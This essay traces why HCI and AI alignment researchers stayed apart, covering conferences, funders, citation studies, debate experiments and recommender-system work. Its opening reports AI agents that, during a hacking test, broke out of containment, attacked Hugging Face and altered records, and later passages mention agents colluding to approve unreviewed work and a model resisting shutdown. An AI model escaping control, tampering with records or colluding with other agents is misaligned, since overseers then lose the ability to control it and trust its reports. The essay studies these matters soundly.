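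The attack is weak evidence that machines have outgrown human understanding. The agents showed no superhuman intelligence, and they left so many messages that investigators could reconstruct what they had done. The attack is better evidence against Li's claim that a tool has no values except human ones. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They did it for the sake of a test, much as the robot in the 2016 paper shuts off its vision to get a reward.

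Li could correctly answer that people designed the test, removed the safeguards and chose what to reward. But Russell's argument against fixed objectives also starts from the mistakes people make when choosing them.

The editorial's remedy would probably have prevented this attack, and it is close to what Shneiderman had recommended for years. But OpenAI failed to contain the agents even though it was running a hacking test and had good reason to expect an escape attempt. The altered records are also a problem for Shneiderman's audit trails.

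### High capability without disaster

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to keep improving but still want people to control it by fairly ordinary means. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare it to electricity, which took decades to change nearly everything. A new method has to become a useful product, and then organizations have to change how they work, which they do slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A test of a model measures only the first of these steps.

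They also distinguish capability from power. An AI that could run a hospital's pharmacy has no power over the pharmacy until someone connects the AI to the drug cabinets, and the hospital can first require a good record in less critical work. People can also keep control without approving every decision, by using audits, monitoring, limited access and automatic cutoffs, so a user who cannot judge the AI's work may still be able to restrict what it does.

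Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that build resilience, preparing society to withstand harm instead of relying on the model to behave safely. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive e-mail often lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, so they would rely more on e-mail filters and other protections for the recipient.

If they are right, someone can accept most of the predictions about capability and still prefer HCAI's remedies. Their argument is weakest where it assumes that people decide how much access a machine gets, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face took access nobody had given them. A good record in minor work also proves little about a machine that behaves well only because people are watching. A defender could reply that gradual adoption gives people time to find such failures, as it did with Hugging Face, and that the damage there was limited.

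Kapoor has since said that attackers could have a temporary advantage over security specialists in the next few years because defenses take time to adapt, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*. This fits his emphasis on resilience, but it also means society may be least resilient while AI is improving fastest.

People can agree about how capable AI will become and still disagree widely about its risks. For "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk" (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them forecasters with good records. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work. Yet the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by then at about 20%, and the skeptics put it at about 0.1%. The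 skeptics were few and were not HCI researchers, so the result doesn't establish what the human-centered AI community believed. According to ASIS International, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that views on loss of control ranged from implausible to likely enough to worry about.

Some of the dispute was about whose suffering to address first. Kate Crawford argued in the *New York Times* in 2016 that a superintelligent machine might be the greatest threat to people who had little else to fear from technology, but that AI was already harming people who faced discrimination. A defendant whom faulty software labels as dangerous deserves attention however capable AI later becomes.

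Lovely reports that AI ethics researchers mostly think the speed of progress is overstated and often dismiss general intelligence as science fiction, or even as a hoax that draws attention away from present harms. Better models weaken the argument about capability but not Crawford's. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, still objects that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence. She would rather see rigorous assessment of specific dangers, such as using AI models to operate nuclear systems.

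### How positions have moved

In 2024 Li publicly opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and sought help from a group of experts that Li led with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment.

Their "California Report on Frontier AI Policy" (June 2025) takes extreme risks more seriously than Li had in her interviews. The group was unsure whether those who warned of them were right, but thought that if they were, doing nothing would be very harmful. It argued that lawmakers need not wait for a disaster, just as nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. It recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, let outsiders test their models, protect whistleblowers and report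 dangerous incidents. California adopted several of these ideas in a law that September.

The report had three leaders and followed a bitter fight over the bill, so it doesn't prove that Li had changed her mind. Its recommendations were also easy for both sides to accept, because outside testing can reveal both bias in a model and attempts to deceive its developers, and people can support requiring such tests without agreeing on which problem matters more.

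AI100's view has shifted further. Its 2026 report found that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" and that older ethical concerns need more attention than ever, according to *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026). The panel admits that the 2021 panel did not foresee ChatGPT. Stanford HAI asks in *AI100* (2026), an announcement of a talk by the panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge, why insiders in the field underestimated how far larger models would go. The panel also complains that the public has had little say in how companies develop AI, an issue Crawford raised when HAI opened.

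Yolanda Gil, who co-chairs the AI Index, an HAI project, told the USC Information Sciences Institute that she was "absolutely optimistic" about AI, though she thought public concerns about safety were real and deserved serious attention.

John Etchemendy, HAI's co-founder, called fears about general intelligence unrealistic in 2019. In September 2026 the institute held a discussion of the Hugging Face attack. Diyi Yang, a computer scientist there, was less surprised by the agents' behavior than by its scale, since researchers already knew that models take shortcuts. She described an unpublished experiment she had run in which one AI agent did a job and another evaluated it, and the two colluded to approve unreviewed work. Rob Reich, a political scientist, compared companies that evaluate their own models to students who grade their own exams. He also asked what it would mean to possess knowledge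 that no human understands, which is close to the problem that scalable oversight tries to solve.

None of the speakers thought an off switch would be enough. Yang pointed out that "AI" could mean a single model, a network of agents or software already built into a product, so someone would first have to decide what to switch off. She added that overreliance, lost skills and disrupted jobs have no obvious off switch.

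## How did venues, funding and publishing habits keep them apart?

HCI and alignment researchers published in different places, applied to different funders and learned to value different kinds of evidence, so each group could easily miss the other's work. Several studies have tried to measure a similar gap, but they mostly compare AI safety with AI ethics. Nobody seems to have directly measured the gap between HCI and alignment research.

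### Conferences, preprints and forums

HCI researchers publish mainly at peer-reviewed conferences. Besides CHI, these include CSCW, on how groups work with computers, and IUI, on intelligent user interfaces. For a CHI user study, a researcher recruits participants, runs the study, submits the paper in September and presents it the following spring.

Alignment researchers also submit papers to machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR, but many first post their work on arXiv, a site for papers that have not yet passed peer review. Others post it on LessWrong, a web forum popular with people interested in rationality and AI risk. LessWrong has a more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, even people who work in alignment must earn the trust of existing members to join, for example by posting good work on LessWrong.

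Many alignment researchers think peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in his field is like "three years in the rest of the world." David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they avoided machine-learning venues. Some said that they did not know how to write papers for them, or that they were busy and nobody wanted to write them. Others said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and those researchers have even less reason to submit a paper to CHI, a human-computer interaction conference.

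These habits also make work harder to find in searches of the academic literature. *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens* (2020) found relatively little published work in the main indexes and had to use Google Scholar, where quality varied widely, to find important preprints. Even *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), a review meant to connect the fields, does not list LessWrong or the Alignment Forum among its sources. It drew its 34,190 papers from conference collections and added others from arXiv and related work.

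### What counts as a contribution

Suppose a researcher watches 15 physicians correct AI-drafted discharge letters and finds that they overlook missing diagnoses when the letter is well written. CHI reviewers could accept this as a contribution because it explains how people use the tool. Reviewers at a machine-learning conference would probably want a method that reduces the omissions and works on other tasks. Readers of the Alignment Forum might wonder what would happen if the model left out diagnoses on purpose, and would consider a careful argument about such a model even if nobody had built one.

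*Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) says that HCI methods are often treated as "add-ons rather than core alignment strategies," because researchers design them for particular kinds of work and have not extended them to general-purpose models. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, complains that researchers have studied training algorithms closely but treat the interface people use to give feedback as an implementation detail. Both papers propose a larger role for HCI, so their writers have an interest in showing that others neglect it.

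Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who works on both subjects, attributes the neglect to incentives. In her 2024 blog post *who understands alignment anyway*, she accepts that HCI researchers could help with narrow problems, such as how to ask raters to compare two answers. But machine-learning researchers could probably solve those themselves, perhaps with help from psychology. She thinks HCI is more useful when it makes people reconsider the goal, much as a good statistician may tell a client to collect different data. Machine-learning researchers trying to finish a paper have little reason to invite that kind of help.

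Hullman advised HCI researchers who wanted influence to learn machine learning and publish at its conferences. One reader commented that a typical alignment researcher would see the interface as one of many places where an advanced system could fail, and would worry more about the others. Hullman replied that many people in HCI would be offended to hear that their field was only about the interface.

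Eric Gilbert of the University of Michigan argues in the one-page *HCC Is All You Need* (2024) that alignment, or at least "the sensible kind," is a branch of human-centered computing, which has worked for over 40 years on fitting technology to people. He then makes fun of the difference in style by restating his argument as an equation "in an effort to observe norms." His list of what HCI already studies, including who the users are, what they want and whether their wishes are stable, is persuasive for everyday assistants. But he deliberately sets aside the concern about superhuman machines, which was why much of the alignment community existed.

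### Money and careers

American academics in HCI often apply for funding from the National Science Foundation, whose Human-Centered Computing program has other researchers judge proposals. In the early 2020s, a small project could receive up to $600,000 over three years. Universities also support HCI research, and companies such as Google and Microsoft employ HCI researchers.

Federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, according to Transformer, so nonprofits in the field turned to donors who feared the effects of very capable AI. Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and an early funder of Russell's center, has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on what it calls "navigating transformative AI." It is also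 Transformer's main funder, though the article is critical of the community it funds. Jaan Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, mostly from a donation by Elon Musk.

Human-centered AI was not poor by comparison, since Stanford hoped to raise more than $1 billion for its institute. The Future of Life Institute's grants averaged about $190,000, much less than the limit for a small NSF project. The case applicants had to make probably mattered more than the amounts. An NSF panel judges a project by what it will add to research on people and computers, while a donor worried about catastrophe judges it by whether it will make one less likely. The study of 15 physicians would do better with the panel. Funding plausibly kept the groups apart in this way, but the evidence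 is circumstantial, because nobody seems to have compared similar researchers who received different kinds of money.

Donors have also paid for training, including MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to alignment with mentors. Applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years, and its acceptance rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the community that these programs feed. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and advanced AI have become one "epistemic community," whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. They analyze its online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*,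 takes a job building language models and spends her free time reading safety papers on the forums. A student could follow this path without meeting an HCI researcher.

Money could also arrive quickly, according to the study. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through the FTX Future Fund, and this money strengthened many of the community's organizations. The fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community survived.

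Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe this community in depth and leave out parallel ones. Their study helps explain how the alignment community sustains itself, but it can't show that the community is more closed than HCI, where students also learn from their supervisors which questions and conferences matter. The study appeared in a journal issue whose editors, in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, criticized the influence of a few industrialists on computer science.

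Personal networks also affect hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer it was much easier to hire someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. That is a sensible way to save time in a small field, but it disadvantages applicants whose references come from HCI.

### What the network studies measured

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. They counted a paper as "pure" safety or ethics if it matched only one field's keywords, and as "mixed" if it matched both. To study collaboration, they kept the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers.

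They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. For safety researchers the share was 73.5%, and for ethics researchers 68.2%. These figures fit together if the overall share is:

within-group share = (safety–safety + ethics–ethics) / all collaborations

Of every 100 collaborations, about 47 would then be between two safety researchers, 36 between two ethics researchers, and 17 between one of each. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, only about half of the collaborations would have been between two people in the same group.

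The division is real, but the headline figure probably exaggerates it. About 51% of the 4,564 authors had a mixed record, and the figure works only if the calculation left them out or assigned them to one side. Roytburg and Miller also report that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields, and conclude that contact depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the share was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration has little to do with safety and ethics. They did not compare the gap between the two fields with those between other specialties, such as translation and speech recognition, whose researchers may also rarely write together.

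The study covers 12 conferences, none of which is an HCI venue, and excludes preprints and forum posts. It measures the distance between AI safety and AI ethics, so it is only indirect evidence about HCI.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined how papers in AI ethics and AI safety discuss the other field. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. Safety had no peer-reviewed conference, so they gathered 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. About 75% of the ethics papers never referred to AI safety, and 60% of the safety papers never referred to AI ethics. They classed 95.4% of all the papers as "disengaged" from the other field.

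A paper on fairness in bank loans would get that label just for keeping to its subject, even though the label suggests deliberate avoidance. A language model assigned the labels, and the researchers' ratings at first agreed with it only moderately (0.48 and 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their ratings. They also found that methods involving the people affected by a system, which are common to HCI research, were almost entirely absent from the safety papers.

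The best data on HCI itself comes from *HCI Papers Cite HCI Papers, Increasingly So* (Chen, 2023), which examined citations of papers published between 2010 and 2020 at CHI, CSCW and UIST, a conference on interface technology. Newer papers received a smaller proportion of their citations from outside a set of about 40 core HCI venues. The trend remained when Chen counted only citations from the first five years after each paper's publication, so it is not only because newer papers have had less time to become known elsewhere.

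Chen suggests a harmless explanation: HCI venues may simply have grown faster than others. The data fits the idea that HCI was becoming more inward-looking as alignment research grew. But it doesn't separate alignment papers from other papers outside HCI, so it can't show that alignment researchers in particular ignored HCI.

### Does long-term risk distract from present harms?

Roytburg and Miller identify a "distraction argument" behind much of the distrust between safety and ethics researchers. According to this argument, money, talent and public attention are limited, so spending them on an unlikely catastrophe leaves less for harms that AI already causes. Those harms fall mostly on marginalized groups, who then have to wait for justice until researchers have dealt with the more speculative risk.

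In *The Artificiality of Alignment*, Jessica Dai similarly complains that public debate has confused speculative future danger with real present harm. Critics also suspect the companies' motives. As Transformer describes it, company leaders warn that their own models could be catastrophic, then present themselves as the people who can build them safely.

Some HCI researchers shared the distrust, though they were not the main party to this dispute. Gilbert writes that the term "alignment" became prominent among "researchers/enthusiasts/grifters" interested in general intelligence and cryptocurrency, and mentions claims that link it to eugenics. Readers from the alignment community might well stop reading before they reach his useful list of HCI research. On the other side, some engineers complain that AI ethics researchers call for "justice" or "inclusivity" without explaining what to change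 in a model.

The distraction argument can be partly tested. In "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (2025), Hoes and Gilardi report three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence about public concern just after reading a headline, but weaker evidence about the agenda of a legislature or an expert group, where time is limited. The European Union's experts, for instance, fought over whether their guidelines should include a few paragraphs on long-term risks.

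The two communities may compete for money less than critics fear. A donor who wants to prevent human extinction would probably not have given the same millions to research on biased hiring software. Some safeguards, such as outside testing, also serve both purposes.

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that AI safety should cover any work to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy, and that each project should be judged on its merits. This would remove the boundary between the communities and stop people from dismissing a problem because a different community studies it. But funders with limited money would still have to choose between projects, and those who disagree about the probability of catastrophe would choose differently.

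Open hostility is rare in the research papers themselves. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers rejected the other field's approach outright. Most authors did not mention the dispute.

### Did institutions cause the separation?

Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between safety and ethics are more social and institutional than intellectual. Their data cannot establish this, because people who disagree about which problems matter also tend not to write papers together.

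Different beliefs at least partly explain the separate institutions. Most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently, Krueger told Transformer, so people who took it seriously had reason to set up their own forums and find their own donors. Those who expected human-level AI within a few years also had reason not to wait for reviewers. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said someone with such expectations might think, "We can't be standing around writing."

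Ruiqi Zhong, who later worked on the experiment in which RLHF made wrong answers more convincing, wrote in *Explaining AI Alignment as an NLPer* (2023) that HCI and alignment researchers shared many goals but "barely talk to each other." He also emphasized beliefs, and thought that different expectations about AI progress led the two groups to different topics. If human raters make mistakes, for example, an HCI researcher might improve the rating task, while an alignment researcher might worry more that the AI will learn to exploit those mistakes. Zhong had moved into alignment from language research and was giving his impression, without data.

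Institutions can separate people even when they agree on what to study. Some researchers in natural language processing and some in AI safety study what happens inside language models. The language researchers have complained that newcomers from safety don't engage with their conferences and so "reinvent" existing methods. Someone would miss a useful paper on the same subject because they read different literature, not because they hold different views about superintelligence.

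The alignment community's forums and donors aren't the whole reason for the separation either, since AI and HCI were rivals long before LessWrong existed. Russell's center is at a university and publishes at peer-reviewed conferences, yet its research stayed far from user studies for years. Hullman describes a similar distance between HCI and ordinary machine-learning researchers, who also have professorships, peer review and government grants. She recalls that many in HCI bristled when Michael Jordan, a prominent machine-learning researcher, called for a new "human-centric engineering discipline," as if their own field did not exist.

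The two communities probably separated because they had different questions and beliefs, and institutions then kept them apart. A better way to test this would be to track researchers who changed venues or funders without changing their views, and see whom they started to cite.

### Venues and funding by 2026

Alignment has become a popular subject in computer science departments. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, called it a "super, super hot topic" and said universities had no shortage of students for it. Researchers who wanted to connect the fields could meet at established conferences. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (2025) lists events that one organizer started at CHI and CSCW as well as at ICLR, NeurIPS and EMNLP, a language-processing conference. The new International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds conferences on both safety and ethics, although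 Roytburg and Miller note that its call for papers still tends to put them in separate tracks.

Funding has changed less. Coefficient Giving has changed its name and funds universities as well as nonprofits, but Transformer reports that donors close to effective altruism still dominate the field.

Since about 2022, companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind have restricted what their staff may publish, a newer barrier for HCI and alignment researchers alike. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff search papers for anything unflattering, which discourages people from starting projects they may never be allowed to release. University researchers also have limited access to the most capable models, so an HCI researcher may be unable to study how people work with a new system until the company releases it.

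## Where did the two communities meet before 2024?

HCI and alignment researchers had attended the same conferences since at least 2017, but they rarely worked together before the reviews of bidirectional alignment. A few had worked together on recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on sites such as YouTube.

### Asilomar and the Partnership on AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in California. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists the attendees, who included Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, all known for their warnings about advanced AI. Eric Horvitz, who wrote the principles for mixed-initiative systems, was one of the seven scientific organizers. Daniel Weld, who later helped write Microsoft's guidelines, and Kate Crawford also attended.

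The main sessions covered the economics of automation, human-level AI, superintelligence, and law and ethics. None was about how people use AI systems, and the word "augmenting" appeared only in the title of a panel on work. At a workshop just before the conference, Russell, Adrian Weller of Cambridge and three others spoke about value learning, or how a machine could work out what people want.

The conference produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. The Future of Life Institute drew up a list from existing reports, surveyed the attendees and revised the list with small groups at the meeting. It kept only principles that at least 90% of attendees supported. Principle 10 calls for AI whose goals align with human values, as Russell wanted. Principle 16 calls for people to choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI, which is close to Shneiderman's view.

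According to the Future of Life Institute, 5,720 people have signed its *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The principles influenced the European Union's guidelines, but no joint research program followed. The institute's next large conference, "Beneficial AGI" in 2019, had a narrower subject that offered less to people who studied existing products.

The Partnership on AI was meant to be more permanent. Six technology companies founded it in 2016, with Horvitz as one of its first two chairs, and its members came to include Bostrom's institute at Oxford and human rights groups such as Access Now. In 2019 its staff released SafeLife, a simple game for testing whether an AI causes unwanted side effects. In 2020 the partnership launched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm from AI. The two projects served different researchers, and neither required them to work together. Access Now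 left in 2020, saying it had seen no evidence that the partnership had influenced its corporate members.

### AIES and Distill

The Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) first met in February 2018, and Ryan Carey presented a paper there on how a machine uncertain of people's preferences might still resist shutdown. In "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared an AI's objective to an employment contract. No contract covers every situation, so courts and social norms fill the gaps. The two researchers argued that AI would need something similar.

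AIES still meets every year, but it is mostly an ethics conference. It brought alignment researchers together with philosophers and lawyers more than with HCI researchers, who could already publish their user studies at CHI.

Distill, an online journal founded in 2017, came closer to collaboration. Its founders included Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, and Shan Carter, who had designed interactive graphics for the *New York Times*. For "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018), they worked with Arvind Satyanarayan, a visualization researcher, and others on interfaces for examining a network that labels photographs. A reader could point to part of a picture and see what the network had detected there and how that affected the label.

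Carter and Michael Nielsen also revived Engelbart's program in "Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence" (2017). In one example, a designer makes a typeface bolder with a slider while a neural network redraws all the letters. So the same journal published both research on augmentation and research that alignment researchers used.

Distill's volunteer editors suspended the journal in 2021. They had burned out and had come to doubt that the field needed a journal like theirs. Olah's group at Anthropic kept the interactive style for its own papers on language models, but outsiders can't submit work to a company's research site.

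### Irving and Askell's experiments on debate

Distill also published the most direct invitation from alignment researchers to people who study human behavior, Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). Irving and Askell argue that when an AI is trained on people's judgments, as in RLHF, better machine learning will not fix the result if those judgments are poor. The judgments can be poor because people are biased, lack specialist knowledge, and would need too long to think through some questions.

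Debate is supposed to help people judge AI advice. Suppose two AI systems advise a woman on a vacation, and one recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. She might never have thought of the passport, but she can follow the argument and pick a winner.

The developer trains both systems only to win, so the method depends on the hypothesis that the most convincing argument leads to a true and useful answer. Because this hypothesis is partly about human judges, researchers cannot test it by studying the machines alone. Irving and Askell suspected that judges above some threshold of ability would improve, because the debaters would point out facts and biases they had missed, while judges below it would get worse, because the debaters would learn to exploit their weaknesses.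 Nobody knew which side of the threshold most people were on.

The same problem affects one possible remedy, a team of judges who vote. If each judge is independently right with probability p, the probability that the majority of n judges is right (for odd n) is:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. With 11 judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time. Judges who share a bias are not independent, so adding more of them may not help much.

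In 2019, AI systems could not hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play both debaters and the judge. They adapted the idea from the "Wizard of Oz" technique in HCI, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine, though nobody would be hidden in their version.

A good test needs a question whose answer the experimenters know and the judge doesn't. The false answer must be plausible, the debaters must know more than the judge, and the judge must be able to check some facts. The test should also exclude signs, such as tone of voice, that give away a human liar but not an AI.

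They had tried two versions informally. In the first, both debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one lied about it. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew on it and, at the end, one pixel chosen by each debater. The honest debater usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller areas. But the judge could spoil the game by asking each debater to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, because people find it hard to lie that fast.

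In the second version, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before judges who knew little about it. Even the layperson who attended the first debate believed the liar, because she had misunderstood the question and the honest debater had not noticed. HCI researchers would recognize this unnoticed misunderstanding as a fault in the design of the task. Irving and Askell then let a judge ask questions during the debate.

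Irving and Askell also wanted to know whether debate could reduce discrimination by people screening job applications, whether training improves judges, and whether someone who judges well in one subject also judges well in others. HCI researchers had relevant experience, since many of their experiments tested when people accept a machine's bad advice. But Irving and Askell did not include HCI among the fields they invited to help, which ranged from psychology and economics to neuroscience and law.

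At the time, Irving and Askell announced that OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists, and they were meeting regularly with researchers connected to Stanford's center for the behavioral sciences. Alignment and language researchers did most of the experiments that followed. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people at OpenAI, and in 2020 they reported that a dishonest debater could make an argument so long and tangled that the honest one could not find the flaw.

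A group at New York University then tested debate on difficult reading questions. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that showing people one argument for each of two answers did not make them more accurate. In "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues let human debaters argue at length before a judge who had not read the story. Judges were right 84% of the time, and 74% when they heard from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. This result is encouraging, but reading a story is much easier than the work researchers want debate for. The call led to useful experiments on people but little collaboration with HCI.

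### Aligning recommender systems

Recommender systems suited both communities because they had millions of users and a plainly imperfect objective. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon proposed that effective altruists work on them. They pointed out that the most popular systems optimized whatever was easy to measure, such as clicks and time spent.

A small example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose 30% of the people shown post A click on it, and a fifth of those later say it was worth their time. For post B, 20% click and 70% of those are glad they did. Then:

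worthwhile clicks on A = 0.30 × 0.20 = 6%

worthwhile clicks on B = 0.20 × 0.70 = 14%

A system that ranks posts by clicks puts A first, although B serves people better.

At the Partnership on AI, Jonathan Stray proposed a way for companies to use measures of a community's well-being in their AI (Stray, 2020). In *What are you optimizing for?*, he, Steven Adler and Hadfield-Menell examined how companies had already changed recommender systems to serve values such as fairness and accuracy. They call the usual method "values engineering," in which people label examples, for instance as worthwhile or not, and the company trains a program to predict the labels. They found that this had worked for various problems, but that companies dealt with them one at a time and seldom involved users. They looked to alignment research for ways to learn values directly from the people affected, and also proposed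 participatory design. Vendrov and Nixon joined them for a 2021 version of the paper.

The collaboration grew with *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), whose coauthors included researchers from Meta, Google, Spotify and the Partnership on AI, as well as the HCI researcher Amy Zhang. Stray then worked at CHAI, Russell's center, whose 2022 announcement describes the paper as a catalog of relevant values with ways to design for them and options for regulation.

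Stray and colleagues published the work in a journal in 2024. The open problems they list include designing controls that people will really use and finding feedback that does not rely on behavior. Someone who watches videos until 2 a.m. may wish she had stopped at midnight, so a system that learns only from what she watches will get her preferences wrong. HCI and alignment researchers can both help with that problem. But companies earn money from clicks, and listing the problems does not make them give up that income.

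### Stanford's report and two workshops on one day

In August 2021 more than 100 researchers at Stanford published "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models." One section covers how people might interact with such models, and another covers safety and alignment, including the possibility that a future model could cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goal. Different people wrote the two sections, and the report does not address questions that connect them, such as whether a better interface would help someone notice that a model has the wrong goal.

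That December, Michael Muller of IBM and seven others organized an online workshop on human-centered AI at NeurIPS to bring together "researchers and practitioners from the NeurIPS and HCI communities". Its website lists themes such as fairness, privacy, explanation and whether the person or the AI should take the initiative. Shneiderman and four colleagues contributed a paper on keeping people involved in AI systems. None of the accepted papers came from an organization devoted to AI risk, but one organizer, Weller, had spoken about value learning at Asilomar.

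The workshop returned on December 9, 2022, nine days after the release of ChatGPT. Its call for participation listed "reliable, safe, and trustworthy" first among the qualities people associate with human-centered AI. The program from NeurIPS (2022) lists six keynote speakers, none from an AI risk organization. They included Timnit Gebru, who studies AI's present harms, and Fernanda Viégas, who co-founded Google's PAIR group.

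Two contributions dealt directly with alignment or safety. Sarath Sreedharan and Subbarao Kambhampati, who had been on a panel at Asilomar, complained that most solutions to value alignment "sideline the human" or make unrealistic assumptions about people. They proposed a new formal definition of the problem based on research into explanation. Researchers including Meredith Ringel Morris argued for value sensitive design in a talk called "Beyond Safety."

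NeurIPS held another online workshop that day, on machine-learning safety. Dan Hendrycks and four others organized it. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022) describes it as the first workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, to the organizers' knowledge, to discuss existential risk explicitly. The organizers offered $50,000 in prizes for explaining how a paper related to that risk.

The two workshops overlapped for five hours, from 7 a.m. to noon Pacific time, so no one could hear both discussions live, although NeurIPS recorded many of the talks. The safety workshop also included work on people, according to NeurIPS's *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*. Two examples would have suited the other workshop. Marius Hobbhahn, Eric Landgrebe and Barnes had surveyed about 1,000 American workers and found that they generally liked the idea of settling moral disagreements by reflection,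 such as a debate between well-meaning experts. Dorsa Sadigh, who had helped write the interaction section of Stanford's report, spoke about fitting robots' representations of the world to people's.

### The National Science Foundation's safety program

In February 2023 the National Science Foundation invited proposals for a program on safe AI in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, which are both close to effective altruism. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) set aside $20 million over two years, with up to $1.5 million per project. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant toward the program as part of its work on risks from advanced AI.

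The terms allowed for work from both communities. The relevant failures included AI "competently achieving unintended objectives," a worry Russell shares, and safety could include reliability when people make mistakes. Applicants had to define safety precisely and support their claims with proofs or rigorous tests. An HCI researcher could have met these requirements with a careful experiment, but they better suited engineers who prove, for example, that a robot will not hit a wall.

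Engineers of that kind won most of the money. NSF announced $10.9 million for the first 11 projects, which were mainly about robots, vehicles, power systems and mathematical guarantees. A Harvard project dealt with near-term and long-term risks from generative AI, and a project at UCLA and the University of Illinois aimed partly to align AI with human values. None of the published summaries mentions a study of users.

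The grant holders met at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. Most had backgrounds in control theory, formal verification, or systems that combine software with machinery, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). The organizers also invited specialists in machine-learning theory and language processing to broaden the discussion. Yet their report names human-AI interaction as one of four communities that the work needs, to find out what guarantees people want in each situation. It also notes that people may perceive a system as unsafe even when it meets the engineers' definition of safety. The NSF has since archived the call for proposals, so this advice came too late to affect who received the grants.

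### Why no shared agenda followed

Many of these meetings brought alignment researchers together with ethicists, lawyers, psychologists or control engineers, but only a few HCI researchers. Those few appeared repeatedly, as did a handful of others such as Weller and Kambhampati. Such people can introduce two fields to each other, but they cannot give either field a reason to change what it studies, especially when their colleagues publish and seek funding elsewhere.

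Contact between the two communities produced research when participants had something specific to work on. Distill's contributors could examine the same neural network, and Stray's group could examine the same news feeds. At Asilomar, the participants only had to agree on wording. The work on recommender systems lasted longest, probably because the companies running them took part and both communities could see that the systems' objective was wrong.

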